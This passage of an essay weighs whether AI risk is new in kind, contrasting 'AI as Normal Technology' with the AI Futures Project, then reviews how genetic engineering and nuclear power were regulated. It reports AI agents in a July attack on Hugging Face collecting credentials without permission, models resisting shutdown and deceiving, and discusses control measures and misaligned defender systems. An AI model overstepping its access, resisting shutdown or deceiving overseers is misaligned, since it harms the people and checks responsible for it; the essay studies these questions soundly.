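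### Ruin by accumulation

The catastrophe discussed so far is a single event, like a war. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this decisive existential risk, and one example is a superintelligent system taking over within a short time. She contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken institutions and economies until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

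*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists harms that could add up in this way, including mass unemployment, power concentrated in a few companies or states, and people no longer being able to tell true reports from false ones. These harms could happen without any single AI system misbehaving. In 2002, Bostrom called a category of slow endings "whimpers", but it concerned an advanced civilisation gradually losing what people value over a much longer time.

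A hypothetical example shows how a gradual path can look safe for a long time. Suppose the yearly chance of an irreversible collapse is one in 10,000 today and grows by a tenth each year as societies become more fragile. The chance of surviving is 89% over the first 50 years but 27% over 75 years. A regulator who compares each year with the last would never see anything alarming, because the yearly chance always rises by the same tenth.

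Along this path, the claim that people cannot learn by trial and error is only partly true. They would have decades of ordinary harms to learn from, and existing regulators of banks, elections, employment and the media would be the first to see them. But each regulator would see a manageable problem in its own field, and somebody would have to add the problems up. Raman and colleagues widened their work for a similar reason. Their November 2024 draft covered only malicious uses of dangerous capabilities. After consulting others, they added slow harms from AI in critical areas, such as job losses and large-scale discrimination.

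The accumulative path also complicates the claim that scale alone makes a risk different in kind. Every loss before the last is of a familiar size, so no loss like the one Parfit describes warns people of what is coming. The final shock may be no larger than earlier ones, so a government that looks only for enormous events could overlook it. A long series of losses, each different only in degree at the time, can wear down people's ability to recover until they lose it permanently.

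## The view that AI is the same in kind as earlier technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, April 2025) is the best-known case for treating AI risk as the same in kind as earlier risks. They expect most of the harm from AI to build up gradually. They worry more about inequality, job losses, surveillance and a weakened press than about a machine that seizes power, and they think these harms will be extremely serious but are unlikely to be existential.

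In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the title phrase to describe current AI, predict how it will develop in the foreseeable future, and recommend how people should treat it. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be small. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

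Many readers thought Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's paper "AI as Normal Technology" sorted technologies into normal and abnormal ones. In a guide published later in 2025 in their newsletter of the same name, they deny this and say only that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They add that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but it would not have shown that they were answering people who expect superintelligence. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, also takes "normal" as a contrast with the most extraordinary claims about AI.

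In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum objects to the label because Narayanan himself expects AI to automate a large and growing share of human work, which the contributor considers highly abnormal. Both can be right because they classify AI for different purposes. Automation on that scale would probably force systematic changes in tax and welfare law, which would make AI exceptional by Calo's moderate standard, but aviation-style audits and product liability could still be the right way to prevent accidents.

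### How fast AI spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms decide to use the products, and use then spreads through society as organisations and laws adjust. They argue that benefits and harms arise mainly when people use AI, so institutions have time to respond even if research moves very quickly.

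The main precedent for this view is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, electric power did little for productivity. Gains came when factory owners rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

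"AI as Normal Technology" cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The survey's researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour of work with AI produced about a quarter more. Even if a far better model did those hours of work instantly, the speedup formula for partly automated work limits the productivity gain to 1/(1 − 0.035) − 1, or about 3.6%. Better models therefore make little difference to the economy until people use AI for more of their work.

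The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, disputes six parts of this case in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Scott Alexander and his colleagues deny that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible. They also deny that controlling AI systems is enough without making them share human aims, that policymakers can set "speculative" risks aside, and that distant risks need no preparation.

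On the first point, they argue that the most aggressive users, rather than cautious hospitals, set the pace. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The figures differ so widely because the surveys covered different doctors and used different questions, and some count a doctor who has tried a chatbot once the same as one who consults it for every patient.

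Evidence from 2026 supports both sides, depending on the measure. OpenAI's annualised revenue was over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, and over $40 billion by August 2026, according to The Business Times. That fits the AI Futures Project's view that willingness to pay is growing at historic speed. But *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reported that 22% of American firms used AI, up from 18% eight months earlier. MIT Sloan reported a study in which AI raised programmers' activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted, on similar evidence, the argument that AI is like earlier technologies in its effect on jobs, but he doubted the same argument about safety.

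Slow adoption gives little protection against people or systems that can do harm without anyone else adopting the technology. In their reply to Thompson, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor grant this for attackers. The attack on Hugging Face is a harder problem for them because it happened while OpenAI was testing its models, with no product launch or slow change in working habits between the models' new abilities and the harm. They could answer that running an agent with a route to the internet already counts as using it. That would keep their claim true, but there would no longer be the delay they rely on.

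### Limits on what AI can do

The argument that AI progress has speed limits starts from the fact that learning by trial and error can be dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because each mistake on the road could kill someone. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, with far less experience than a machine needs. The limit therefore depends on how efficiently a learner uses data, and AI systems could improve at that.

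Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual picture of superintelligence, in which machines are as far above people as people are above mice. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which they say people have always gained through tools. They therefore think AI should be compared with people who use AI. In most important work, they expect trained people with tools to perform close to the limit that chance imposes on anyone. They made this testable by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

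Alexander sees no reason why the limit on forecasting accuracy should fall at the human level. In 1980 the best forecasters anyone knew of were professional pundits, but researchers later found exceptional amateurs, and then teams of them, who did better. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that he has taken them to mean a biological limit. Better polls and tools improve human forecasts too, so the human level that AI is compared with also rises.

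The essayist oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), thinks the comparison between AI and people who use AI is rigged, since any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in its users. The essayist cites chess, where a person working with a computer used to beat the computer alone, but by about 2013, in this account, the human partner had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the chess result to speed of calculation, which they think matters little in forecasting.

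Recent evidence casts some doubt on two predictions by Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI will not meaningfully outperform teams of people at forecasting or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures, as oliviahelens reports them, put language models ahead of the median member of the public and about 20% behind the best human forecasters, with parity by mid-2027 if the trend stays linear. Parity would not refute the forecasting prediction, which is about meaningfully outperforming teams. On persuasion, Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* that Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive in conversation than the most expert people they could recruit. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) also report that the AI systems raised nearly three times as much in donations as professional canvassers. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted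 tests with donations, because people often give to charity willingly. A fair test would need an act that goes against the person's interests and that they would later regret, and an ethics committee is unlikely to approve a large test of that kind.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep growing quickly, so METR's finding of a time horizon of at least 16 hours does not count against them, though it does fit the AI Futures Project's expectations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of that project, published a forecast in 2021 of what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions eerily accurate and say Kokotajlo conceded that its social predictions had mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

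### Control and defences outside the model

AI safety researchers distinguish alignment, which means making a system pursue the aims its developers or users intend, from control, which means limiting the damage it can do whether or not it is aligned. Narayanan and Kapoor favour control. They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is advertising shoes or stealing passwords. Training it to refuse would block honest users, and a criminal could split the job into harmless-looking parts. They would put the main defences where the harm would occur, using spam filters, browser warnings and staff training.

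Narayanan and Kapoor would use the same defences against a misaligned system, and would add audits, monitors, automatic cut-offs and the security rule of "least privilege", which gives each program only the access its task requires. Organisations also extend trust in steps. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, the owner would stop using it long before anybody let it run a factory. A deceptive system might behave well until it had real power, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They treat this as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, and better AI helps them detect deception.

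The AI Futures Project accepts control as a way to gain time while AI systems are roughly as capable as people. For more capable systems, it compares the problem to espionage. An intelligence agency needs good computer security, but it also has to consider whether its own staff work for the enemy, because password rules don't protect it from them. Similarly, if the defending AI systems are also misaligned, they may not defend anybody. The copies in the July attack raised the same problem of missing independence, which here applies to the defending systems.

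The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (August 2026) placed that attack among ordinary failures of complex systems. Much of the record supports this view, since OpenAI had left off its standard protections and overlooked warnings, and the controls Narayanan and Kapoor list would have caught much of what went wrong. There is less support for their claim that market forces will do the most to keep AI under control. They argued that poorly controlled AI would be too unreliable to make business sense, and gave the self-driving firms Cruise and Uber as examples of careless companies that lost out to Waymo. oliviahelens replies that laboratories racing one another have a reason to tolerate errors. OpenAI's revenue about doubled in the months when its agents were causing these incidents, so customers had not punished it by then.

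### Speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether its true value is zero and further observation or research could settle the matter. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk in this sense. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path was already fixed, so the 2% reflected their imprecise measurements, and better measurements soon resolved the question. Nuclear war is not a speculative risk, because an estimate such as a 10% chance in the next decade mostly reflects decisions that people have not yet made, which cannot be observed in advance.

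Alexander and his colleagues call the distinction incoherent because an all-knowing observer would put either event at 0% or 100%. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter put its chance before 2050 at 16% or less and another quarter at 40% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor's own worries fail the test too, because nobody knows whether AI will on balance weaken social trust. oliviahelens accepts the distinction but classifies AI the other way, because the outcome depends on billions of future decisions about how to use AI, not on one fixed trajectory.

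Nuclear risk and AI risk do differ in what people know about them. The risk of nuclear war cannot turn out to be zero, because thousands of warheads exist and two nuclear weapons have been used in war. No one has seen an AI system cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goal, and research might show that the systems people actually build never would. It is less clear that this difference should change how much anyone worries.

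Take a possible loss of $100 billion, with an overall probability of 3%, and a protective measure that costs $2 billion. The expected loss is $3 billion, so the measure is worth buying. Now suppose that the 3% really means a nine in ten chance that the risk is zero and a one in ten chance that it is 30%. The expected loss is the same. But if $100 million of research would reveal which is true, a planner could do the research and buy protection only if the danger is real, at an average cost of

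0.1 + (0.1 × 2) = 0.3

billion dollars, or $300 million. Waiting saves $1.7 billion, as long as the answer arrives before the danger does. If the danger may come first, the planner is back with an expected loss of $3 billion and should buy the protection now.

The distinction therefore helps in deciding whether to wait. With the asteroid, astronomers had seven years and needed only a few weeks. With AI, some of the decisive evidence may come only from systems capable enough to be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor want more research and make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy, but they see no point in planning for the world that might follow the one they describe, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have planned for computers. The AI Futures Project replies that people now wish earlier generations had acted sooner on antibiotic resistance and climate change,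 and that a crisis 50 years away would still fall on their children.

### Which past cases count

These disputes rest on a disagreement about the reference class, the set of past cases from which people estimate the likelihood of a new one. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly assume that AI, despite the obvious differences, resembles past technologies closely enough that people should expect the usual patterns unless there is specific evidence against them. oliviahelens rejects the comparison with electricity, arguing that earlier tools helped people to think and act, while AI imitates thinking itself.

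The choice largely determines the answer, as four candidate classes show.

| Reference class for AI | What happened in the past cases | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet | Effects took decades, and societies adapted | Large, gradual change that existing methods can manage |
| Weapons of mass destruction | States built treaties and inspections, and came close to disaster | Special controls, with some luck |
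| Changes in the pace of economic growth, such as farming and industry | Growth sped up by about 250 times, then about 60 times | Sudden acceleration |
| The arrival of a more capable rival species | Neanderthals died out after modern humans reached Europe | Possible extinction |

The growth figures come from the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote in 2008 that the world economy was doubling about every 15 years. A third change like the earlier two would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson argues from history, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, but he uses different precedents and reaches the opposite conclusion. He has only two precedents, though, and researchers still argue about why the Neanderthals disappeared.

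Narayanan and Kapoor predict how AI will spread from how past technologies spread. But they also say that no useful reference class exists for the chance of an AI catastrophe, so they distrust forecasters' probabilities for one. Both claims can be true, but if there is no reference class, history cannot show that a catastrophe is unlikely either. The economists Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar counted 24 general-purpose technologies since people began to farm, and none of them ended civilisation. By the 3/n rule for accident-free trials, that record cannot rule out a risk of up to roughly 12% per technology. The record is even weaker evidence than this suggests, because nobody would be left to compile the list if one of the 24 had killed everyone.

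### Whether the claim of a new kind can be refuted

Critics of the view that AI risk differs in kind also object that no observation could count against it. When someone points out that past fears about technology were exaggerated, defenders answer that AI is different. When a critic mentions a practical obstacle, such as slow factories or suspicious regulators, defenders answer that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around it. Evidence from present-day AI does not help the critic, because the claim concerns a future system that nobody has specified, and defenders can credit that system with whatever abilities the argument requires. The lack of a possible test may partly explain why people who know the same facts put the chance of disaster at 1% or at 50%.

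These critics also object that anyone can make the argument about anything. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff called their history of eight centuries of financial crises *This Time Is Different* (2009), after the belief that investors held before each crash. Historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery or how much the internet added to growth, so it seems odd to trust a prediction about an unprecedented machine more than their accounts of past events.

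The philosopher Imre Lakatos made the complaint more precise in 1970, though he was writing about science in general. Scientists seldom drop a theory at the first contrary result, and he thought they were right not to. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They explained Mercury's deviations the same way, but never found the planet they proposed, which they named Vulcan. Lakatos accepted an added assumption if it predicted something new that observers then found, and he considered a theory degenerating if it only explained away its failures.

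By this standard, the claim that AI risk differs in kind has at least one success. In 2008, when no machine resisted shutdown or gathered resources, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with many different goals would have incentives to do both. Experimenters have since seen models resist shutdown, and agents in July collected credentials they had no permission to use. The old story of a machine that turns the world into paperclips looks weaker as a prediction. It suggests a system that takes its orders too literally, but most of the July agents knew that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway. The predicted runaway acceleration has not appeared.

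Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is also hard to prove wrong. They call it almost a tautology for people who share it, and they say that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone doubt it. When they compare AI with humans, every advance in AI also strengthens the human side, so the comparison is unlikely to go against them. oliviahelens adds that an argument from continuity, carried to its limit, would imply that no change could ever be greater than those before it. Both sides do make predictions that could prove wrong, though, and these deserve more weight than general claims that "AI is different" or "AI is normal".

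### When a mechanism outweighs the record

The usual answer to the charge is that a known cause can override a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. As an example, the AI Futures Project cites an article from 3 March 2020 in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps on the new coronavirus. "Growthers" saw cases multiplying in Wuhan and correctly expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" noted that most frightening outbreaks fade and that the forecast relied on several unproven assumptions.

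Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how much a mechanism can add. It multiplies the odds from past cases by a ratio, namely how likely the new evidence would be if the danger were real, divided by how likely it would be if it were not:

new odds = old odds × ratio

People who agree about history could still disagree about what new evidence means. Suppose one outbreak in 50 becomes a pandemic, which gives odds of 1 to 49. By early March 2020, the coronavirus was spreading in Italy, Iran and South Korea. If such spread was 45 times more likely for a future pandemic than for an outbreak that would fade, the odds became 45 to 49, or a 48% chance. Suppose, for illustration, that AI catastrophe has the same starting odds. Someone who thinks ordinary carelessness explains the July attack might judge the attack twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it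 isn't, and arrive at about 4%. Someone who sees it as an early form of loss of control might judge it 20 times as likely and arrive at 29%.

A plausible mechanism for disaster can mislead when nobody has measured its parts. In 1910 astronomers detected cyanogen, a poisonous gas, in the tail of Halley's comet and calculated that the Earth would pass through the tail. Some people concluded that everyone would die. Their reasoning was sound except about the amount of gas, which was too small for anyone to notice. People who warned early about Covid in 2020 had measurements of how quickly cases doubled. For AI, researchers have measured how long a task models can handle, and companies publish estimates of how much research AI does. Nobody has measured whether research would speed up without limit once AI does all of it, which is the measurement the case for catastrophe most needs.

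### What should change each side's mind

In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement (AI designing its own better successors) arrives. They do not think it would change much by itself, because most limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. In an interview published by O'Reilly, Narayanan said he did not expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception to past patterns. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, presented at a conference in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity".

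That condition may never apply, even if the AI Futures Project is right. The group forecasts growth that keeps getting steeper without any discontinuity, and compares it to a mountainside that is perfectly smooth but still fatal to ski down. A fair test would therefore look at rates of change. The group expects the self-improvement loop to begin 2 to 10 years after its 2025 essay, so if there is no sign of one by 2035, its main claim will have been wrong.

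| Question | Would count against the normal technology view | Would count against the claim of a new kind | Record in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | AI takes over high-stakes work in a few years, ahead of the institutions around it | Much more capable AI still takes decades to have large effects | Revenue has grown quickly, effects on output slowly |
| Self-improvement | AI does nearly all AI research and progress speeds up sharply | AI does nearly all the research and progress stays steady | Anthropic says its model Claude led 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February |
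| Control | Agents get past independent safeguards that a company has applied properly | Such safeguards go on working as agents become more capable | Most failures happened where safeguards were missing or badly set up |
| Human ability | AI clearly beats trained teams at forecasting, or talks people into costly acts | AI levels off near the best human teams | AI leads experts in persuasion and trails the best forecasters |

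Anthropic's figure calls for caution because the company used its own models to make the ratings and people still supervised the work. Even so, a jump from under 1% to 26% in six months casts some doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's judgment in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement.

Waiting for the answer is also safer for some rows than for others. If AI spreads faster than expected, governments can respond late, though the delay would do some harm. If agents defeat properly applied safeguards, people might learn of it from a loss of control, too late for the knowledge to help. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to develop their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on standard tasks, into an early warning system that reports when agents become capable enough to have large effects in a given field. They think that capability is necessary for such effects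 but not always sufficient, so even after a warning the two sides would still disagree about how well the barriers outside the model would hold.

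## How the question was decided for genetic engineering, nuclear power and the internet

Governments had to decide whether genetic engineering, nuclear power and the internet needed their own rules before anyone knew much about the dangers, and their answers differed. Genetic engineering is the closest precedent for the AI debate. A scientific committee answered the question in almost the same words people now use about AI, and the United States and Europe went on to treat the same genetically engineered plants differently.

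### Genetic engineering in the United States

In the early 1970s, biologists developed recombinant DNA techniques, which let them cut a gene out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. In 1974 a scientific committee asked researchers to pause some of these experiments while the dangers were studied, and in February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, turned the precautions into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines required stronger containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous and banned the release of engineered organisms outdoors. According to the National Academies Press' *Historical Overview of Nucleic Acid Biotechnology*, many of the feared laboratory risks turned out to be greatly overestimated or nonexistent, and NIH began to relax its requirements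 in 1978.

Outdoor tests caused more trouble. In September 1982 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, hoping to protect crops from frost, asked NIH to let them test bacteria from which they had deleted the genetic information for a protein that helps ice form. NIH approved, but opponents sued, and in 1984 a federal court stopped the test because NIH had not adequately considered the environmental effects. The bacteria reached a field only in 1987. The researchers had added no foreign gene, and bacteria without the protein also occur in nature. They needed NIH's approval because of how they had made the bacteria rather than what the bacteria could do.

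The Reagan administration set out a different approach in June 1986, in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology*. Agencies would rely on existing laws, and a product's use would determine which agency reviewed it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took food and medicines, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took microbial pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture took plants. The administration chose this approach partly because existing laws could protect the public sooner than new ones and no single statute seemed able to cover so many kinds of product. Officials also did not want to hold back a young industry.

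The best-known scientific argument for this approach came a year later, in 1987, when a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found no evidence of unique hazards in recombinant DNA techniques or in moving genes between unrelated organisms. It concluded that the risks of releasing engineered organisms were "the same in kind" as those of releasing unmodified organisms or organisms modified by other methods. Regulators should therefore consider the organism, the environment it would enter, and how many organisms people would release and how often, rather than the method of modification.

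This comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because the unmodified organisms include the rabbits that overran Australia. The committee claimed that ecologists already knew which questions to ask about engineered organisms, not that the organisms were safe. It also objected to how regulators had acted. The National Research Council's *Introduction of Recombinant DNA-Engineered Organisms Into the Environment* (1987) blames the perception that genetic engineering was wholly distinct for rules that were stricter than those for conventional breeding.

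The National Research Council's *Field Testing Genetically Modified Organisms* (1989), written by a second committee, explains how to apply the finding. The test for a proposed field trial is whether people are familiar enough with the organism and the environment to judge the risk. If they are, and similar introductions have proved harmless, the trial can go ahead under ordinary practice. If they aren't, reviewers ask whether they can confine the organism and what would happen if it escaped. Plants passed more easily than microbes because breeders had tested hundreds of millions of plant varieties in fields over decades. The committee considered only small trials and left out human health and large-scale farming, so people who cite the report in favour of commercial crops go beyond what it covers.

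American practice never followed the principle completely. Under the 1986 framework, EPA reviewed microbes that combined genetic material from dissimilar organisms, and the Department of Agriculture required permits for organisms containing material from a plant pest. Both triggers depend on how developers made the organism. Most engineered crops fell under the department's rule because developers commonly used a plant-infecting bacterium to carry genes into them. In 2011 the department decided that it could not regulate a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass, because the company had inserted the genes another way and used no pest DNA. In 2016 it reached the same conclusion about a mushroom edited to brown more slowly. In 2020 it exempted many plants that conventional breeding could have produced, but a federal court struck that rule down in December 2024.

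Calling the risks "the same in kind" also did not settle which microbes EPA should review. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in 1992 that EPA had been trying to issue a rule since 1984. The White House objected in 1988 that EPA's draft would cover more microbes than their risk justified, issued new guidance in 1990, and then withdrew the definition on which EPA had based its next draft. EPA completed the rule in 1997. The older laws also had gaps. Fogleman (1987), in *Regulating Science*, pointed out that Congress had written them for finished products, not research, and that it was unclear whether an engineered organism counted as a "chemical substance".

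### Genetic engineering in Europe

The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) defined a genetically modified organism (GMO) as one whose genetic material had changed in a way that does not occur naturally by mating or natural recombination. Anyone who wanted to release one had to submit a risk assessment and wait for written consent, which the authority could give only if it was satisfied that the release would be safe. Releases were to grow step by step, with each step depending on the results of the last. The Council's reasons were that living things reproduce, cross frontiers and can have irreversible effects, which is equally true of organisms that have not been genetically modified.

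The directive exempted techniques that breeders had long used safely, such as mutagenesis, in which they expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep the useful mutants. Mutagenesis produces many random changes, most of them never examined, while a recombinant technique usually adds a few known genes. The exemption was therefore based on experience, much like the American committee's test of familiarity. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) replaced the older directive, kept the definition, and made the precautionary principle part of its stated aim.

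Gene editing then blurred the line. Tools such as CRISPR can change a few chosen letters of a plant's DNA without adding anything from another species, and the result may be identical to a natural mutation. Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, went to court with eight other groups over herbicide-resistant varieties made by newer forms of mutagenesis. In July 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that such plants were GMOs and exempted only techniques with a long safety record. The court's *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018) explains that the new techniques could have the same effects as inserting a foreign gene and could produce new varieties "at a rate out of all proportion" to the older ones.

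A long safety record takes years to build up, so the exemption's assumption fails if varieties arrive faster than anyone can monitor them, even though producing the same thing faster looks like a difference in degree. The judges did not develop this argument, and many scientists thought the result absurd. EU Law Analysis (2018) quotes the plant scientist Stefan Jansson, who had been growing an edited cabbage. "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO," he said, and he wondered whether he had to dig it up.

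The ruling was also hard to enforce. Laboratories can usually detect a foreign gene, but no test can show whether a small change came from editing, breeding or chance. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted by 431 to 201, with 29 abstentions, for a new law that relaxes the rules for edited plants (Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026)). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) puts edited plants that nature or conventional breeding could also have produced in category 1 and exempts them from the GMO rules. All other edited plants it covers go into category 2 and still need authorisation, though with a lighter risk assessment.

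To stay within category 1, a breeder may insert or replace up to 20 nucleotides (letters of DNA) at a time and delete any number. The breeder may also use longer sequences if they already exist in plants that could be crossed with the crop and do not break up an existing gene in a way that is new to those plants. No gene may have more than three of the small changes in the part that codes for a protein, and the total may not exceed 20 for each basic set of chromosomes. Rice has two sets and may have up to 40 changes, while bread wheat has six and may have up to 120.

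Nothing abrupt happens to a plant at the 21st nucleotide, so the limit is a different kind of threshold from k = 1 in a reactor. Legislators wanted a line that officials could check and picked one within a continuous range. Alexandra Molitorisová and Aleksandra Hubar-Kołodziejczyk, in Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), say the distinctions have little scientific basis. They add that some critics find the exemption too risky, while others find it too narrow to attract investment.

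Two kinds of plant can't enter category 1 however small the change: those made to tolerate a herbicide and those made to produce a known insecticide. This exclusion depends on the trait, as the American committee had recommended. But a variety that gets the same herbicide tolerance from radiation breeding stays exempt, even though legislators acknowledged that herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds whatever the breeding technique. The technique also still matters for category 1 plants. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports that a public database will list them, that seed bags will carry a label, and that organic farmers may not use them. According to the European Commission, the law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, and until then edited plants remain under the old rules.

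### What the two approaches did to approvals, costs and safety

American regulators have cleared more than 100 engineered crop varieties for planting, and over 90% of the country's maize, soya and cotton is engineered. EU farmers, mostly in Spain, commercially grow only one engineered crop, an insect-resistant maize that dates from 1998. But the EU has authorised dozens of engineered crops for import, largely as animal feed, so its rules have restricted cultivation much more than use in the food chain.

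The technique-based trigger explains only part of this gap. The 1990 directive gave national authorities 90 days to respond to an application, but the delay came from governments that did not want to approve anything. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that the EU had in effect stopped approvals between 1999 and 2003, causing undue delay. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban cultivation even of approved crops, and more than half have done so for all or part of their territory.

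Figures on cost come mainly from industry. In 2011 the consultancy Phillips McDougall surveyed large seed companies for the trade association CropLife and put the average cost of bringing an engineered trait to market at $136 million, including about $35 million for regulation. These companies sell in many countries, so the survey cannot show how much of the $35 million was due to European rules. A regulatory cost that large favours large companies and crops planted over huge areas. A breeder who gets a similar trait by irradiating seeds pays almost none of it.

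The safety record broadly supports the 1987 finding. Officials at two White House offices, CEQ and OSTP, reviewed American biotechnology rules and stated that no approved product had caused significant environmental harm, though they were judging their own government's approvals. In 2016 a committee of the National Academies compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten engineered food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they mostly had not. It found no differences that it could attribute to the food, but such a comparison could miss a small effect.

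Harm did follow from what the crops were designed to do. American farmers sprayed one herbicide, glyphosate, over tolerant crops year after year, and weeds that survive it are now a serious problem. As the committee's reasoning implies, the same thing could happen with tolerant crops from ordinary breeding. Splitting regulation by use also caused problems. EPA approved an engineered maize called StarLink for animal feed only, because it could not rule out that people might be allergic to it. In 2000 activists found it in taco shells, and companies recalled hundreds of products. Government doctors found no evidence that StarLink had caused the allergic reactions people reported, but farmers and grain merchants had been unable to keep it out of human food.

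Europe's record does not show whether its stricter rules prevented any harm, because Europe had few engineered crops and nobody knows which crops European companies would have planted without the rules.

### Nuclear power

Congress wrote new law for nuclear energy and never seriously tried to fit it into existing law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, passed a year after Hiroshima, gave the federal government ownership of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of nearly all the facilities that made it. A new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ran them. The Act also created a class of secrets called "restricted data", covering weapons, the production of fissile material and its use for power. Unlike other government information, restricted data is secret from the start, without an official having to classify it, even if a private citizen works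 it out independently.

The government tested this rule in 1979, when it persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The writer had no access to classified documents. Six months later a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case.

Physics and the war made such a strict law possible. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that bombs use. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 25 kg of it as roughly enough for one weapon, so even a perfect separation process would need at least

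25 ÷ 0.0071 ≈ 3,500 kg

of natural uranium, and real processes need more. The wartime plant for separating it at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was one of the largest buildings in the world. Inspectors can weigh uranium and watch a few large sites. The government also owned all of this already because the Army had built it, so Congress did not have to take an industry away from anyone. Even so, the law did not keep the bomb American. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested one in 1949. Britain, which had worked on the wartime bomb and which the Act cut off, tested its own in 1952.

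In 1954 Congress let private companies build and run reactors under licence. A company needed the Atomic Energy Commission's approval to build a plant and again to operate it. Congress later gave the industry its own liability scheme, the Price-Anderson Act. In 1974 it split the commission because the same officials were both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and it gave the regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

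The special category depended more on a material's connection to the weapons programme than on its danger. Hospitals used both radium and cobalt-60 in radiation treatment for cancer. The commission licensed cobalt-60 because it came from reactors, but radium occurs in nature, so Congress left it to the states until it extended the commission's powers in 2005. Similarly, a radioactive isotope made in a reactor needed a federal licence, while the identical isotope made in a particle accelerator did not. Congress had made this distinction mainly to control bombs, and there was no reason to make it when protecting patients from radiation.

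### The law of the horse

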